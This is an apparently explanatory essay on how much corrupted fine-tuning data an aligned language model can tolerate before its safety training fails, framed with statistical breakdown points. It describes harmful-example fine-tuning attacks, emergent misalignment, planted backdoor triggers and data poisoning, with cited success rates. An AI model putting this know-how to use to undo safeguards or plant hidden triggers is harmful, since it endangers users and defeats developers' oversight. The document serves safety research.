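# What fraction of corrupted fine-tuning data an aligned model can tolerate

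## Fine-tuning an aligned model on data of mixed quality

Fine-tuning is the further training of a finished language model on a smaller set of examples, so that it does one job better or answers in a particular style. A company might use it to turn a general chatbot into a support agent for its own products. Microsoft's *Fine-tuning considerations*, a guide for its cloud customers, gives hundreds to a few thousand pairs of prompt and response as a typical set. The pairs come from several places, and possibly nobody has checked them all. Some will be wrong, and a few may be harmful or planted by an outsider. The question is what fraction of the set can be bad before the model's safety training fails. Statisticians call this limit the breakdown point of an average or a regression line, but it is much less clear whether a language model has one.

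Here, an aligned model is one that refuses harmful requests and does not misbehave unprompted. Developers add both behaviors after pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which a model learns to predict the next word of a vast body of text. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, point out that this alignment work constrains the model as its developer releases it. A customer who fine-tunes the model changes the weights that produce these behaviors, so the behaviors may be lost.

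### How the training works

In supervised fine-tuning each example has a system prompt *s* (the standing instructions), a user message *u* and a target answer *a*. Qi and colleagues write the procedure as a search for the change in weights, Δθ, that minimises the sum over all examples of

−log p(*a* | *s*, *u*; θ + Δθ),

where θ stands for the weights of the original aligned model. Put plainly, training makes each target answer more probable after its prompt. The sum has no term for whether an answer deserves imitation, so a harmful answer enters it on the same footing as a good one.

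Harmful and harmless examples may change an aligned model by different amounts even when training treats them the same way. An aligned model gives harmful answers a low probability, so its loss on them starts high and training has to change the model a lot to fit them. In *Jailbreak to Protect*, Ham, Jang and colleagues (2026) found that the aligned version of Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta, had a higher loss on harmful data than a copy they had already trained to comply with harmful requests. Both versions still had room to learn from harmless data.

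Preference training uses comparisons between answers instead of example answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the better of two answers to the same prompt, and developers fit a separate reward model to predict those choices. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a reward model. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, relative to a frozen reference copy of the model.

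Updating every weight of a large model is expensive, so many customers use low-rank adapters (LoRA) instead. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen et al., 2021) freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and learns only an addition to it, the product BA of two thin matrices. If W₀ has *d* rows and *k* columns, B is *d* × *r* and A is *r* × *k*, and *r* can be as low as one or two even when *d* is 12,288. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unaltered model. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, the method cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000 and shrank the saved file from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

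Even a change this small can do a lot of damage. Ham and colleagues trained an adapter on 5,000 harmful pairs as a component of a defence, and the model with the adapter attached gave harmful answers to 88.2% of their test prompts.

Several companies sell fine-tuning as a service, and most customers don't own the hardware to do it themselves. In the usual form, described in OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide, the customer uploads a file of prompts and answers, picks a base model, starts a job and receives an identifier for the new model. The file must hold at least 10 examples, and OpenAI suggests starting with 50. OpenAI is now closing its service. According to its *Deprecations* page, it stopped accepting new organisations on May 7, 2026, and existing customers lose the ability to start jobs on January 6, 2027, though models they have already fine-tuned will run until OpenAI retires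 their base models.

Other providers still offer fine-tuning. Microsoft's cloud offers supervised fine-tuning, DPO and a form of reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes the company's Tinker service, which covers open-weight models from 4 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Tinker customers keep the data and write the training loop, including the loss, while the company supplies the computing. A provider that runs a fixed procedure can build a safety defence into it, but that looks a good deal harder when the customer's code determines what each training step optimises.

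### What counts as a corrupted example

A corrupted example is one that is harmful, wrong, mislabelled or planted by an attacker. Careless errors are probably the most common kind, such as an answer pasted under the wrong question or an outdated refund policy. They come from hurried contractors and old records. OpenAI's guide recommends historical and logged data as raw material, along with answers captured from a larger model. Those answers carry over the larger model's mistakes unless the customer's selection criteria filter them out. Microsoft warns that poor data harms a fine-tuned model's ability to generalise, a concern more about quality than safety.

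Openly harmful examples pair a dangerous request with an answer that complies, where an aligned model would refuse. Attackers insert them on purpose, but a firm can also include them by accident, for instance when it exports chat logs that contain abuse. *Antibody* (2026), which proposes a defence for fine-tuning services, assumes that a user may add harmful data "intentionally or unintentionally". A content filter is more likely to catch these examples than any other kind of corruption.

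Bad advice in a narrow domain is harder to spot. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises experiments in which Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned aligned models on answers containing insecure code. The models went on to write insecure code, but they also gave toxic and troubling answers to general prompts. Researchers call this spread from narrow to broad misbehaviour emergent misalignment. It was most pronounced in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Training on secure code did not produce it, nor did training on insecure code that the examples framed as educational. So whether the same code corrupts a model can depend on the request around it, which a filter that reads only the answers would miss. Such examples could come unintentionally from a contractor who does not know the field or from a scrape of public code.

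Preference data can contain ordinary text with the wrong label. A flipped label marks the worse answer as the preferred one, because a labeller made a careless error, misread the instructions or meant to do harm. Training on that pair teaches the model to favour the worse answer. DPO also gives more weight to pairs that the model currently ranks against their labels, so once the model has learned the right order from the clean pairs, a flipped pair influences training more than a clean one.

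The last kind is an example planted with a trigger, a feature of the prompt that switches on behaviour the model otherwise does not show. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the result as a learned conditional instruction to do what the attacker chose when the trigger appears. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing is likely to pass it. Planted examples can come from public repositories, data vendors, scraped text, or a compromised model that writes training data for another. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Zhang, 2026) reports that planted text amounting to only 0.1% of a pretraining corpus gave a command-line agent a backdoor that survived later clean training. That percentage does not carry over to fine-tuning, because pretraining is a different stage with far more data, but customers who scrape the same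 web for fine-tuning data can pick up planted text in the same way.

In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) identify poisoned checkpoints, as well as poisoned datasets, as a danger to coding agents. A customer who starts from a poisoned checkpoint has a bad model before fine-tuning begins, and counting the corrupted examples in the fine-tuning file will not reveal the problem.

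Fine-tuning on clean data can also weaken safety. Qi and colleagues found this with Alpaca and Dolly, two common sets of harmless instructions, though the effect was smaller than with harmful examples. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports that some harmless-looking data erodes safety about as much as deliberate attacks do. In either case, a model may misbehave even when none of its fine-tuning data is corrupted.

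### The honest customer and the malicious one

If *m* of the N examples in a fine-tuning set are corrupted, the contamination share is ε = *m*/N. Ham and colleagues model customer data this way, as a mixture whose harmful share can be anywhere from 0 to 1. They assume that the provider does not know this share.

A tolerated share of corrupted data is a meaningful figure for an honest customer who wants a well-behaved model but has some bad data. Suppose a provider could show that a model stays within some limit on misbehaviour up to ε = 2%. Customers could then spot-check their data and go ahead if the checks suggested 0.5% corruption, or clean it first if they suggested 5%. An honest customer's data may still contain examples planted by an attacker, such as someone who seeds a shared dataset. The attacker picks the most damaging examples available but controls only part of the data, which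 is close to what formal contamination models in statistics describe.

A malicious customer can submit a fine-tuning file that is 100% harmful. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, then a current OpenAI model, on 10 harmful examples for less than $0.20, and it became willing to follow nearly any harmful instruction. A guarantee that holds up to 5%, or even 40%, corrupted data offers no protection against such a file. A minimum file size does not help much either, since the attack needed only 10 examples, the minimum OpenAI accepts. The provider has to rely on screening the data, on how it runs the training and on tests of the finished model. Screening alone is unreliable, because ten other examples, none with explicitly toxic content, had much the same effect.

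The ten-example result is poor evidence that alignment tolerates almost no bad data, though people sometimes cite it as proof. Its training set contained only the ten harmful examples, whereas an honest customer wants to know what happens when a few harmful examples are mixed into a much larger set, such as ten among ten thousand.

### How researchers score harm

The harm rate, *h*, is the fraction of test prompts on which the fine-tuned model misbehaves. Almost every group has its own test. Qi and colleagues wrote 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 grade each response from 1 to 5. Their harmfulness rate is the share of responses graded 5. Ham and colleagues use the test prompts from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, and report a harmful score, which is the share of responses that the classifier Beaver-Dam-7B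 flags as harmful. Work on emergent misalignment usually reports a misalignment rate, the share of answers to harmless open questions that a judge model rates as misaligned. Studies of backdoors report an attack success rate, the share of prompts containing the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wanted.

These figures are not directly comparable. A response that GPT-4 grades 4 out of 5 does not count as harmful in the harmfulness rate, but Beaver-Dam-7B might well flag it. The prompts also differ. Ham and colleagues took both their harmful training examples and their test prompts from BeaverTails, and a model may misbehave more readily on requests that resemble its training data. For backdoored models, the result can depend heavily on whether the test includes the trigger. Zhang's largest model had an attack success rate of roughly 92% but behaved normally on clean inputs,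 so a test without the trigger would have measured a harm rate near zero.

Results can be compared reliably within one study that holds the model, test and training procedure fixed. Ham and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on 1,000 examples with no defence and repeated each run with three random seeds. The harmful score was 33.0% with no harmful examples in the set, 75.2% when they made up a tenth of it and 81.0% when they made up all of it. A customer can learn something about tolerance from the rise between the first two figures, but not from comparing the 75.2% with Zhang's 92%, which comes from a different study.

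### A file of 10,000 examples

Suppose a firm fine-tunes an aligned model as a support assistant on N = 10,000 examples. Contractors wrote some of them, others come from old support logs, and a larger model produced the rest. Unknown to the firm, *m* = 100 of the examples are corrupted, so ε = 1%. If an employee checks 100 examples picked at random, the chance of finding no corrupted ones is more than one in three, even if the employee would recognise a corrupted example on sight. Yet corrupted examples come up often in training, because when the data is shuffled into batches of 32, a little over a quarter of the batches contain at least one.

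If the firm adds 10,000 clean examples, the corrupted share halves to 0.5% while the count stays at 100, and it is unclear which number determines what the model learns. Ham and colleagues give one reason not to rely on the share alone. When they held it at 10% and enlarged the training set from 500 examples to 2,500, the harmful count rose from 50 to 250 and the harmful score rose from 61.8% to 80.0%. Some of that increase may come from training longer on the larger set. The kind of corruption also matters. A hundred outdated refund policies and a hundred examples with a planted trigger both make ε = 1% in the original dataset, but they would worry the firm for very different reasons.

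## Contamination and breakdown points in statistics

Statisticians have worked on bad data since the 1960s, mostly for estimating the centre of a set of numbers, a much simpler task than fine-tuning. They have defined exactly what it means for a share ε of the data to be corrupted and for a method to fail, though their results don't carry over directly to language models.

### What the adversary can do

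Peter Huber proposed the most common model in 1964. If clean data follow a distribution P, then under Huber contamination each observation comes from the mixture

(1 − ε)P + εQ,

where Q can be any distribution at all. It is as if a coin that lands heads with probability ε decided, separately for each observation, whether to draw from Q instead of P. The statistician knows neither Q nor which observations came from it. An adversary may choose Q with full knowledge of P and of the estimator, but has to choose before seeing the sample, and can add bad points without taking away good ones.

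Strong contamination drops both restrictions. In the version used in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019), the adversary inspects N clean observations and replaces up to εN of them with arbitrary values. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) also defines an oblivious adversary, who can alter clean points but must choose which share to alter, and how, before seeing the sample.

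Someone who leaves bad examples in a public repository, hoping that a firm will scrape them into its fine-tuning file, resembles Huber's adversary. A contractor with permission to edit the finished file is closer to the strong adversary. A guarantee against strong contamination covers both people, so it is safer, though usually harder to get.

### The breakdown point

Frank Hampel introduced the breakdown point in his 1968 thesis and published it in *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness* (1971). He had been using linear approximations to describe how a little contamination affects an estimator. Hampel recalls in *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* (2005) that he wanted some indication of how far from the clean distribution those approximations stayed useful, and that the simplest one he could think of was the distance at which the estimator's error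 becomes infinite.

Hampel's definition concerns whole distributions, in effect an infinitely large sample. David Donoho and Huber gave a version for real samples in 1983. In the form that Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and groups*, use, the breakdown point of an estimator T at a sample x of N observations is

ε* = (1/N) · min{ *m* : sup |T(x′) − T(x)| = ∞ },

where the supremum runs over every data set x′ that differs from x in at most *m* observations. In words, it is the smallest share of the sample that an adversary must replace to push the estimate as far away as they like. Some statisticians count from the other side. Loh (2023), in *Robust statistics*, takes the largest share that the estimator withstands, which comes out one observation lower.

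The ten numbers 11, 12, 13, 14, 15, 17, 18, 19, 20 and 21 have a mean and a median of 16. If someone types 1,021 in place of 21, the mean rises to 116 and the median stays at 16. A bigger error would move the mean further, without limit, so one bad value in ten is enough to break the mean. In a sample of N values, that fraction is 1/N, which shrinks toward zero as the sample grows. Statisticians therefore say that the mean has a breakdown point of zero.

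An adversary can distort the median more than a careless typist is likely to. To raise it, the adversary replaces the smallest numbers with enormous ones, which removes values from the bottom as well as adding them at the top. The table gives the highest value that each estimate can reach. It includes a trimmed mean, which discards a fraction α of the observations at each end and averages the rest. Here α is 20%, so the two lowest and two highest numbers are dropped.

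| Bad values among the ten | Mean | Trimmed mean (20%) | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 1 | no limit | 17.2 | 17.5 |
| 2 | no limit | 18.3 | 18.5 |
| 3 | no limit | no limit | 19.5 |
| 4 | no limit | no limit | 20.5 |
| 5 | no limit | no limit | no limit |

The median of ten numbers is the average of the fifth and sixth in sorted order. If an adversary makes four of the numbers very large, the median is close to the top of the clean range but still inside it. A fifth bad value takes sixth place, so the adversary can then make the median as large as they like, and its breakdown point is 5/10. The trimmed mean breaks down at the third bad value because it discards only the two largest. In large samples its breakdown point is α, the fraction trimmed from each end.

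Donoho and Huber's breakdown point can also be defined for an adversary who adds bad values instead of substituting them, as in *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (2025). Breaking the median of ten clean numbers then takes ten bad values, twice as many as with substitution, but the bad share is still one half. For other estimators, the share depends more on what the adversary may do, so a tolerated share means little unless that is stated. *When does the Tukey median work?* (2020) examines a version of the median for data with many coordinates. For the symmetric distributions it considers, the breakdown point is 1/3 if the adversary can only add points and 1/4 if they can also remove some.

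### Why one half is the ceiling

If every observation goes up by *c*, a sensible estimate of the centre should go up by *c* too. This property is called translation equivariance, and the mean, the median and the trimmed mean all have it. Davies and Gather prove that no estimator with this property can have a breakdown point above one half, apart from rounding in samples of odd size.

Adding a million to the five largest of the ten numbers gives data set A, and subtracting a million from the five smallest gives data set B. Each differs from the original in five places. But A is also B with a million added to every number, so the estimate for A must exceed the estimate for B by a million. At least one of the two estimates must therefore be half a million or more from the original estimate. The same argument works for any amount in place of a million, so five bad values can always produce an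 arbitrarily large error. When half the data is bad, the values alone don't show which half is correct.

Estimators that don't shift with the data can exceed the ceiling, but they are often undesirable. One that always returns 16 never breaks, because it doesn't depend on the data. Davies and Gather construct a more sensible example, which estimates the slope of a line by least squares and then clamps the answer to lie between −N and N. On clean data it still converges to the true slope as the sample grows, and its breakdown point is formally one because it can't go to infinity. Yet with N = 10,000, an adversary could push the estimate to 10,000 when the true slope is 2, which most people would call broken. Hampel objected that the example plays with asymptotics.

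Clamping can be reasonable when the statistician knows the range of possible answers. But the example shows that infinite error is a poor test of failure for any bounded quantity. A harm rate can't exceed 1, so a breakdown point for alignment will need a finite error threshold.

### Bias below the breakdown point

In the table, the median drifted from 16 to 20.5 before it broke down, so an estimator can be wrong even when it hasn't broken down. The usual measure of this error is maximum bias, the largest error that a share ε of contamination can cause in an infinitely large sample.

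For the median of a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) the calculation is short. The worst Q puts all its weight far out on one side, say the right. The median *b* of the mixture is the point with half the total probability below it, and only clean data lie down there, so

(1 − ε)Φ(*b*) = 1/2,

where Φ(*b*) is the probability that a clean observation falls below *b*. With ε = 10%, Φ(*b*) has to be 0.556, which gives *b* ≈ 0.14. The median has moved by about a seventh of a standard deviation at a fifth of its breakdown point. The shift is 0.43 at 25% contamination, 0.97 at 40% and 2.06 at 49%.

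A better estimator won't remove this error. Huber showed in 1964 that the median has the smallest maximum bias of any estimator that shifts by the same amount as the data. *Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location* (Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar, 2001) starts from this result.

More data won't remove this bias either, and can make confidence intervals less reliable. Fraiman and colleagues simulated 10,000 normal samples in which a fraction of the values were all 4.0. They used an estimator of Huber's that treats observations near the centre as the mean does but caps the influence of those further out. It also has a breakdown point of one half. With 10% contamination, its 95% confidence intervals contained the true centre 91% of the time for samples of 20 observations, but only 39% of the time for samples of 200. The intervals from the larger samples were a third as long, but the bias was no smaller,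 so most of them missed the true centre. At 20% contamination and 200 observations, essentially none contained it.

A high breakdown point also reduces precision when the data are clean. Croux and Haesbroeck report in *Maxbias Curves of Robust Location Estimators based on Subranges* that the median has an efficiency of 64% on normal data, so it needs about 156 observations to match the precision of the mean of 100 observations. A mean that trims 25% from each end has an efficiency of 84%. Trimming 10% from each end raises the variance by only about 6%, according to *Robust estimators*, an online statistics text.

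Croux and Haesbroeck's formula gives the 25% trimmed mean a maximum bias of 0.15 at 10% contamination, compared with 0.14 for the median. The trimmed mean's breakdown point is half the median's, but at 10% contamination the two are almost equally safe and the trimmed mean is more precise. Croux and Haesbroeck therefore recommend it over the median. The same reasoning probably applies to a fine-tuning customer, who should care more about the damage at the contamination share they expect than about the breakdown point.

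### Learning with malicious errors

Fine-tuning is closer to learning a rule from examples than to finding the centre of some numbers. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, studied the simplest case, in which an algorithm learns to sort inputs into positive and negative. Each example it receives is genuine with probability 1 − β. With probability β an adversary supplies it, with unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the true rule and of the algorithm's internal state. Kearns and Li asked how large β can be if the learned rule must still have an error rate below ε on clean data, whatever distribution the clean data follow. For almost any class of rules worth learning, they proved that

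β < ε/(1 + ε).

In this formula, β is the contamination share and ε is the target error, the error rate that the user is willing to accept.

For a target error of 10%, the contamination share has to stay below 0.10/1.10, or about 9.1%, and for 1% it has to stay below 0.99%. In the worst case, a model trained on 10,000 examples cannot reach 99% accuracy if 100 of them are corrupted. This limit holds for every algorithm, however much data or computing it uses.

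The proof resembles the argument with the data sets A and B. Suppose two candidate rules agree on nearly everything but disagree about two rare inputs, *u* and *w*. The first rule labels *u* positive and *w* negative, and the second does the reverse. If the first rule is true, *u* makes up a fraction ε of the genuine positive examples, and the adversary uses every corrupted example to present *w* as positive. A learner that draws positive examples then gets *u* with frequency (1 − β)ε and *w* with frequency β. If the second rule is true, *w* is the rare genuine input, the adversary presents *u* as positive, and the two frequencies swap. The frequencies are equal when β = (1 − β)ε, or β = ε/(1 + ε). The adversary treats negative examples in the same way, so at that value of β the data look identical under both rules and the algorithm can only guess which rule is true.

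Random mistakes do far less damage than malicious corruption. Kearns and Li contrast their result with earlier work by Dana Angluin and Philip Laird, in which each label flips by chance. For some classes of rules, algorithms can tolerate flip rates close to one half, because the correct label for each input remains the more common one. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) classes such random flips as "benign" rather than adversarial noise. Because the gap between 9% and nearly 50% is so large, a firm whose data is corrupted by tired contractors' mistakes should not plan around the malicious limit unless it has reason to suspect an attacker too.

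The limit also assumes the least favourable clean data. Real datasets can be much less vulnerable, and the contamination share alone is a weak predictor of the damage. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran the best attacks then known against simple linear classifiers, adding corrupted examples equal to 3% of the clean ones. The error rate rose by less than 4 percentage points when the task was to tell handwritten sixes from nines, but by more than 30 on the Enron email dataset. They attribute much of the difference to how well separated the classes are, how much each class varies and how extreme the corrupted examples may be. They also discuss the lethal dose conjecture, which similarly links tolerance to the number of clean examples a task requires.

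### Estimates with many coordinates

A neural network has millions or billions of weights, and the median works poorly in that many dimensions. Taking the median of each coordinate separately leaves a small error in every one, and these errors add up. Diakonikolas and Kane show that for normal data in *d* dimensions, with a fraction ε corrupted, the total error can grow like ε√*d*. With ε = 1% and *d* = 1,000,000, that is on the order of 10 standard deviations, compared with on the order of 0.01 for the best possible estimator.

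Removing outliers by eye or by distance doesn't protect the mean from corrupted data. In a million dimensions, a typical clean point already lies about 1,000 standard deviations from the centre. An adversary can put the bad points at the same distance, where each looks ordinary on its own, but all in one direction. If they make up 1% of the data, they move the mean by about 10 standard deviations.

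The Tukey median has an error proportional to ε in any dimension *d*, but it is intractable to compute in general. Ilias Diakonikolas and five co-authors found the first polynomial-time algorithms whose error depends on ε and not on *d*. The most practical ones repeatedly look for a direction in which the data vary more than clean data should, then remove or down-weight the points responsible, until no such direction is left.

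These methods need to know something about the clean data, such as a bound on its variance in every direction. If the statistician can assume only that the variance is at most σ², the achievable error is proportional to σ√ε instead of ε, so at 1% contamination it is about a tenth of a standard deviation. No algorithm can bring the error to zero, because even under Huber contamination an adversary can corrupt the data from two normal distributions so that they look exactly the same, although their centres differ by an amount proportional to ε.

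### A training step is an average

Neural networks learn in small steps. At each step the training program takes a batch of B examples and computes a gradient *g*ᵢ for each one, the direction in which changing the weights would increase the loss on that example fastest. It then moves the weights the opposite way along the average:

θ_new = θ − η · (*g*₁ + … + *g*_B)/B,

where η is the learning rate. Common optimisers such as Adam rescale this average and blend it with earlier ones, but they start from it all the same. The average is an ordinary mean, so it has breakdown point zero. Suppose 31 clean examples in a batch of 32 have gradients of length 1, all pointing north. A single corrupted example with a gradient of length 31 pointing south cancels them, and a longer one reverses the step.

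Averaging has a breakdown point of zero, which means it provides no protection of its own against corrupted data. Any robustness has to come from the size and direction of real gradients, or from something added to the procedure. But a breakdown point of zero doesn't prove that one corrupted example can ruin a model. The breakdown point assumes an adversary who can choose any number, whereas someone who plants training data chooses text, which the network turns into a gradient. With the usual loss, the gradient with respect to the model's output scores has length at most √2 for each token (a word or piece of a word), however improbable the token is. The layers below can magnify this gradient, but only by an amount that depends on their weights. Later batches also pull the model back.

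Many training programs use gradient clipping, which caps the gradient's length at C. The common form computes the average gradient over a batch and then clips it. Suppose C = 1 and a batch has 31 clean examples with gradients of length 1 pointing north, plus one corrupted example with a gradient of length 1,000 pointing south. The average is (31 − 1,000)/32, or about 30 units south, and clipping shortens it to 1. This prevents one batch from wrecking the weights, which is why engineers use it, but the model still takes a step of normal size in the corrupted direction.

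Differentially private training clips each example's gradient before averaging. Clipping to length 1 here makes the corrupted gradient the same length as the others, so the average is (31 − 1)/32, or 0.94 units north. With a clipping threshold of C, replacing *m* of the B examples can move the average by at most 2C*m*/B. This bound is proportional to the contamination share, much as the bias of a robust estimator is when contamination is low. Huber's estimator limits the influence of each observation in a similar way, but it measures distance from its current estimate of the centre, while gradient clipping measures length from zero.

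Either kind of clipping keeps the step finite, so formally it never breaks down, like the clamped slope. The bias remains, and it matters most when the clean gradients are weak. Once a model fits its clean examples well, their gradients shrink and may also largely cancel because they point in different directions. If the clean part of the average has length 0.02, one corrupted gradient of length 1 in a batch of 32 contributes about 0.03 and largely determines the step's direction. A single pass through 10,000 examples in batches of 32 takes 313 steps, and small pushes in the same direction can add up over that many.

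## What a breakdown point for alignment would mean

Averaging and clipping apply to single training steps, but a customer cares about how the finished model behaves. A breakdown point for alignment therefore has to cover the whole training run, relating the fraction of corrupted data in the fine-tuning file to the finished model's harm rate.

### A definition

Suppose a fine-tuning file holds N examples from Huber's mixture of clean data P and corrupt data Q, with a share ε from Q. A training procedure A takes the file and an aligned starting model θ₀ and produces a fine-tuned model. Write H(ε, Q) for that model's harm rate *h*, averaged over the random choice of examples and the randomness of training. Let 𝒬 be the set of corruptions that might occur, and let τ be the harm rate at which the customer would call the model a failure. Then

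ε* = min{ ε : H(ε, Q) ≥ τ for some Q in 𝒬 }.

ε* is the smallest corrupted share at which the most damaging corruption in 𝒬 raises the harm rate to the limit. If no corruption in 𝒬 raises it that far even when the whole file is corrupted, the procedure never breaks down. 𝒬 would have to contain ways of rewriting the file, rather than distributions, to cover a contractor who reads the clean examples and chooses which ones to replace.

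Because a harm rate can't become infinite, someone has to choose the threshold τ above which harm counts as too much, and the breakdown point ε* depends on that choice. In Ham and colleagues' undefended runs, making a tenth of the fine-tuning file harmful raised the harm rate from 33% to 75%. With τ at 50%, ε* is at most 10%. With τ at 30%, it is zero, and with τ at 90%, those runs show no breakdown even when the whole file is harmful.

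Lowering τ either lowers ε* or leaves it unchanged. So does enlarging 𝒬, because the adversary keeps every old option and gains new ones. Changing the other ingredients can move ε* in either direction. A gentler procedure may change the weights too little for the model to learn from the corrupted examples, or it may need so many passes over the data that the model learns more from them. A larger N at the same ε means more corrupted examples, more clean ones and usually more training steps.

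A breakdown point for alignment is close to meaningless unless the harm test is specified, because different tests can give opposite results for the same model. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) reports that after Llama 3.1 8B was fine-tuned on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, its harm rate was well below the original on one set of harmful prompts and above it on another. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) had already reported surprising variation in safety scores after seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up.

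An average can also hide a concentrated failure. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) shows that a model can stay within a limit on average loss of safety while getting worse on a sizeable fraction of safety prompts. For example, a harm rate of 5% on Qi and colleagues' 330 harmful instructions means 16 or 17 failures. All of them could fall in one category of 30 instructions, such as malware, and a customer in computer security would be unlikely to consider that model safe. A separate τ for each category would catch this, but the estimates would be noisier.

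### Reading the evidence

Because the definition uses the words "for some Q", experiments can establish an upper bound on ε* more easily than a lower one. If harmful answers make up 5% of a fine-tuning file and the harm rate passes τ, then ε* is at most 5% for that model, procedure and clean data. A better attack could only lower this bound.

Suppose that in another experiment, outdated refund policies make up 10% of the file and the harm rate stays low. This rules out only one member of 𝒬, so it doesn't prove a lower bound on ε*. Similarly, changing 21 to 25 in the earlier list of ten numbers moves the mean only from 16 to 16.4, and someone who saw this might wrongly conclude that the mean tolerates 10% corruption.

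Proving a lower bound on the breakdown point requires a certificate, which is a proof that changing at most *k* training examples could not alter a given output. If certificates cover safe answers to more than 90% of the test prompts, no corruption of *k* examples can push the harm rate to 10%, so with τ = 10% that file's breakdown point is above *k*/N. Testing more kinds of corruption makes a low ε* less likely but doesn't replace the proof, because an attacker can look for a kind that nobody tried.

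Negative experiments are still useful to a firm that knows what its errors look like. If the errors really are all outdated policies, the firm can shrink 𝒬 to that one kind and learn most of what it needs from a few repeated runs at 10%. It would then be answering the narrower question of where one tolerance curve crosses τ.

Worst-case harm cannot fall as ε rises, provided the adversary may include clean examples in its share. A file with 10% drawn from an even mixture of Q and P has the same composition as a file with 5% drawn from Q, so any attack that works at 5% also works at 10%. The tolerance curve for one fixed kind of corruption, however, may fall as well as rise.

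### Five premises behind a single figure

A single published figure, such as 2%, is usable only if five things are at least roughly true:

1. Clean data leave the model safe, so the harm rate is below τ when ε is zero.
2. The kind of corruption matters little. If it matters a lot, a customer can't judge the risk by counting bad examples.
3. The damage depends on the share of corrupted examples and not on their count, so that 2% means the same in a file of 1,000 as in a file of 100,000.
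4. More clean data never makes things worse, so dilution is always a safe remedy.
5. Ordinary tests reveal the harm, including harm that appears only after a trigger.

Researchers can test the first premise without any corrupted data, by fine-tuning an aligned model on harmless examples and measuring what happens.

### Safety loss from clean data

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO until it complied with none of the harmful requests in HEx-PHI, a benchmark from Qi and colleagues. They then fine-tuned it on 100 ordinary examples from Alpaca, and the attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer) rose from 0% to 66.96%. With 5,000 examples it was 67.88%. None of the data was corrupted, so this set-up has a breakdown point of zero for any τ up to 66%.

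With the settings that Guo and colleagues list for full fine-tuning (five passes in batches of 20), 100 examples give only 25 updates. Using fifty times as much data increased the damage by less than one percentage point, so 100 examples were enough to cause nearly all of it.

The same thing happened without DPO. Versions of the same model aligned by supervised training on refusals also started at 0%. After training on 100 Alpaca examples, the version with 256 safety examples reached 85.7% and the version with 10,000 reached 59.6%. About forty times as much safety data made the increase smaller but didn't come close to preventing it. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B reached 72.4% and 67.5% under the same conditions.

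These runs were harsh, though, and damaged much more than safety. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the original Llama model scored 68.6%. Its score fell to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. A firm that ran even a basic quality check would reject that last model. When Guo and colleagues trained low-rank adapters instead, MMLU was 68.2% after 100 examples and 65.3% after 5,000, while attack success was 2.4% and 44.8%. That last figure is still terrible for a model trained on clean data, and the adapter results are probably a better guide to what a customer would experience.

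A broader survey suggests that the outcome depends on the data and the model. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) did 138 fine-tuning runs on harmless data, using eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Most runs used adapters and 1,600 examples. They counted refusal as weakened if compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points, which happened in 84 of the 138 runs.

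General instruction data weakened refusal the most. Alpaca weakened it in all 21 of its adapter runs on the seven main models, and Dolly in 18 of 21. Data for one narrow task mostly had little effect. After training on GSM8K or medical exam questions, compliance stayed within a few points of the original model's, except in OLMo 2 13B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, where GSM8K raised it by 23 to 35 points. So a customer can't assume a dataset is safe just because it was harmless to another model.

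The first premise is therefore false as a general rule, but it holds for many combinations of model, data and procedure. A provider that knew why clean data does harm might be able to predict for which combinations it holds.

### Competing explanations

Several explanations start from the shape of the loss. For a small change Δθ in the weights, the loss of safety is roughly

½ Δθᵀ F Δθ,

where F, the Fisher information matrix, records how strongly each direction of change alters the model's answers to safety prompts. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, find that a few directions account for most of F. If fine-tuning moved the weights at random, it would almost never hit those directions. With 100 sensitive directions among 8 billion, only about one part in 80 million of the squared movement would fall in them.

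Real training isn't random. If *g* is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start, then after training for a short time *t* the weights have moved by about

−*t* *g* + (*t*²/2)(∇*g*) *g*.

The first term can have no component in the sensitive directions. The second comes from the curvature of the fine-tuning loss and bends the path, possibly towards those directions. If it does, movement in them grows as *t*², and the drop in safety, which depends on the square of that movement, grows as *t*⁴. Doubling the training time early on would then multiply the drop by 16, which might explain why safety seems to collapse suddenly.

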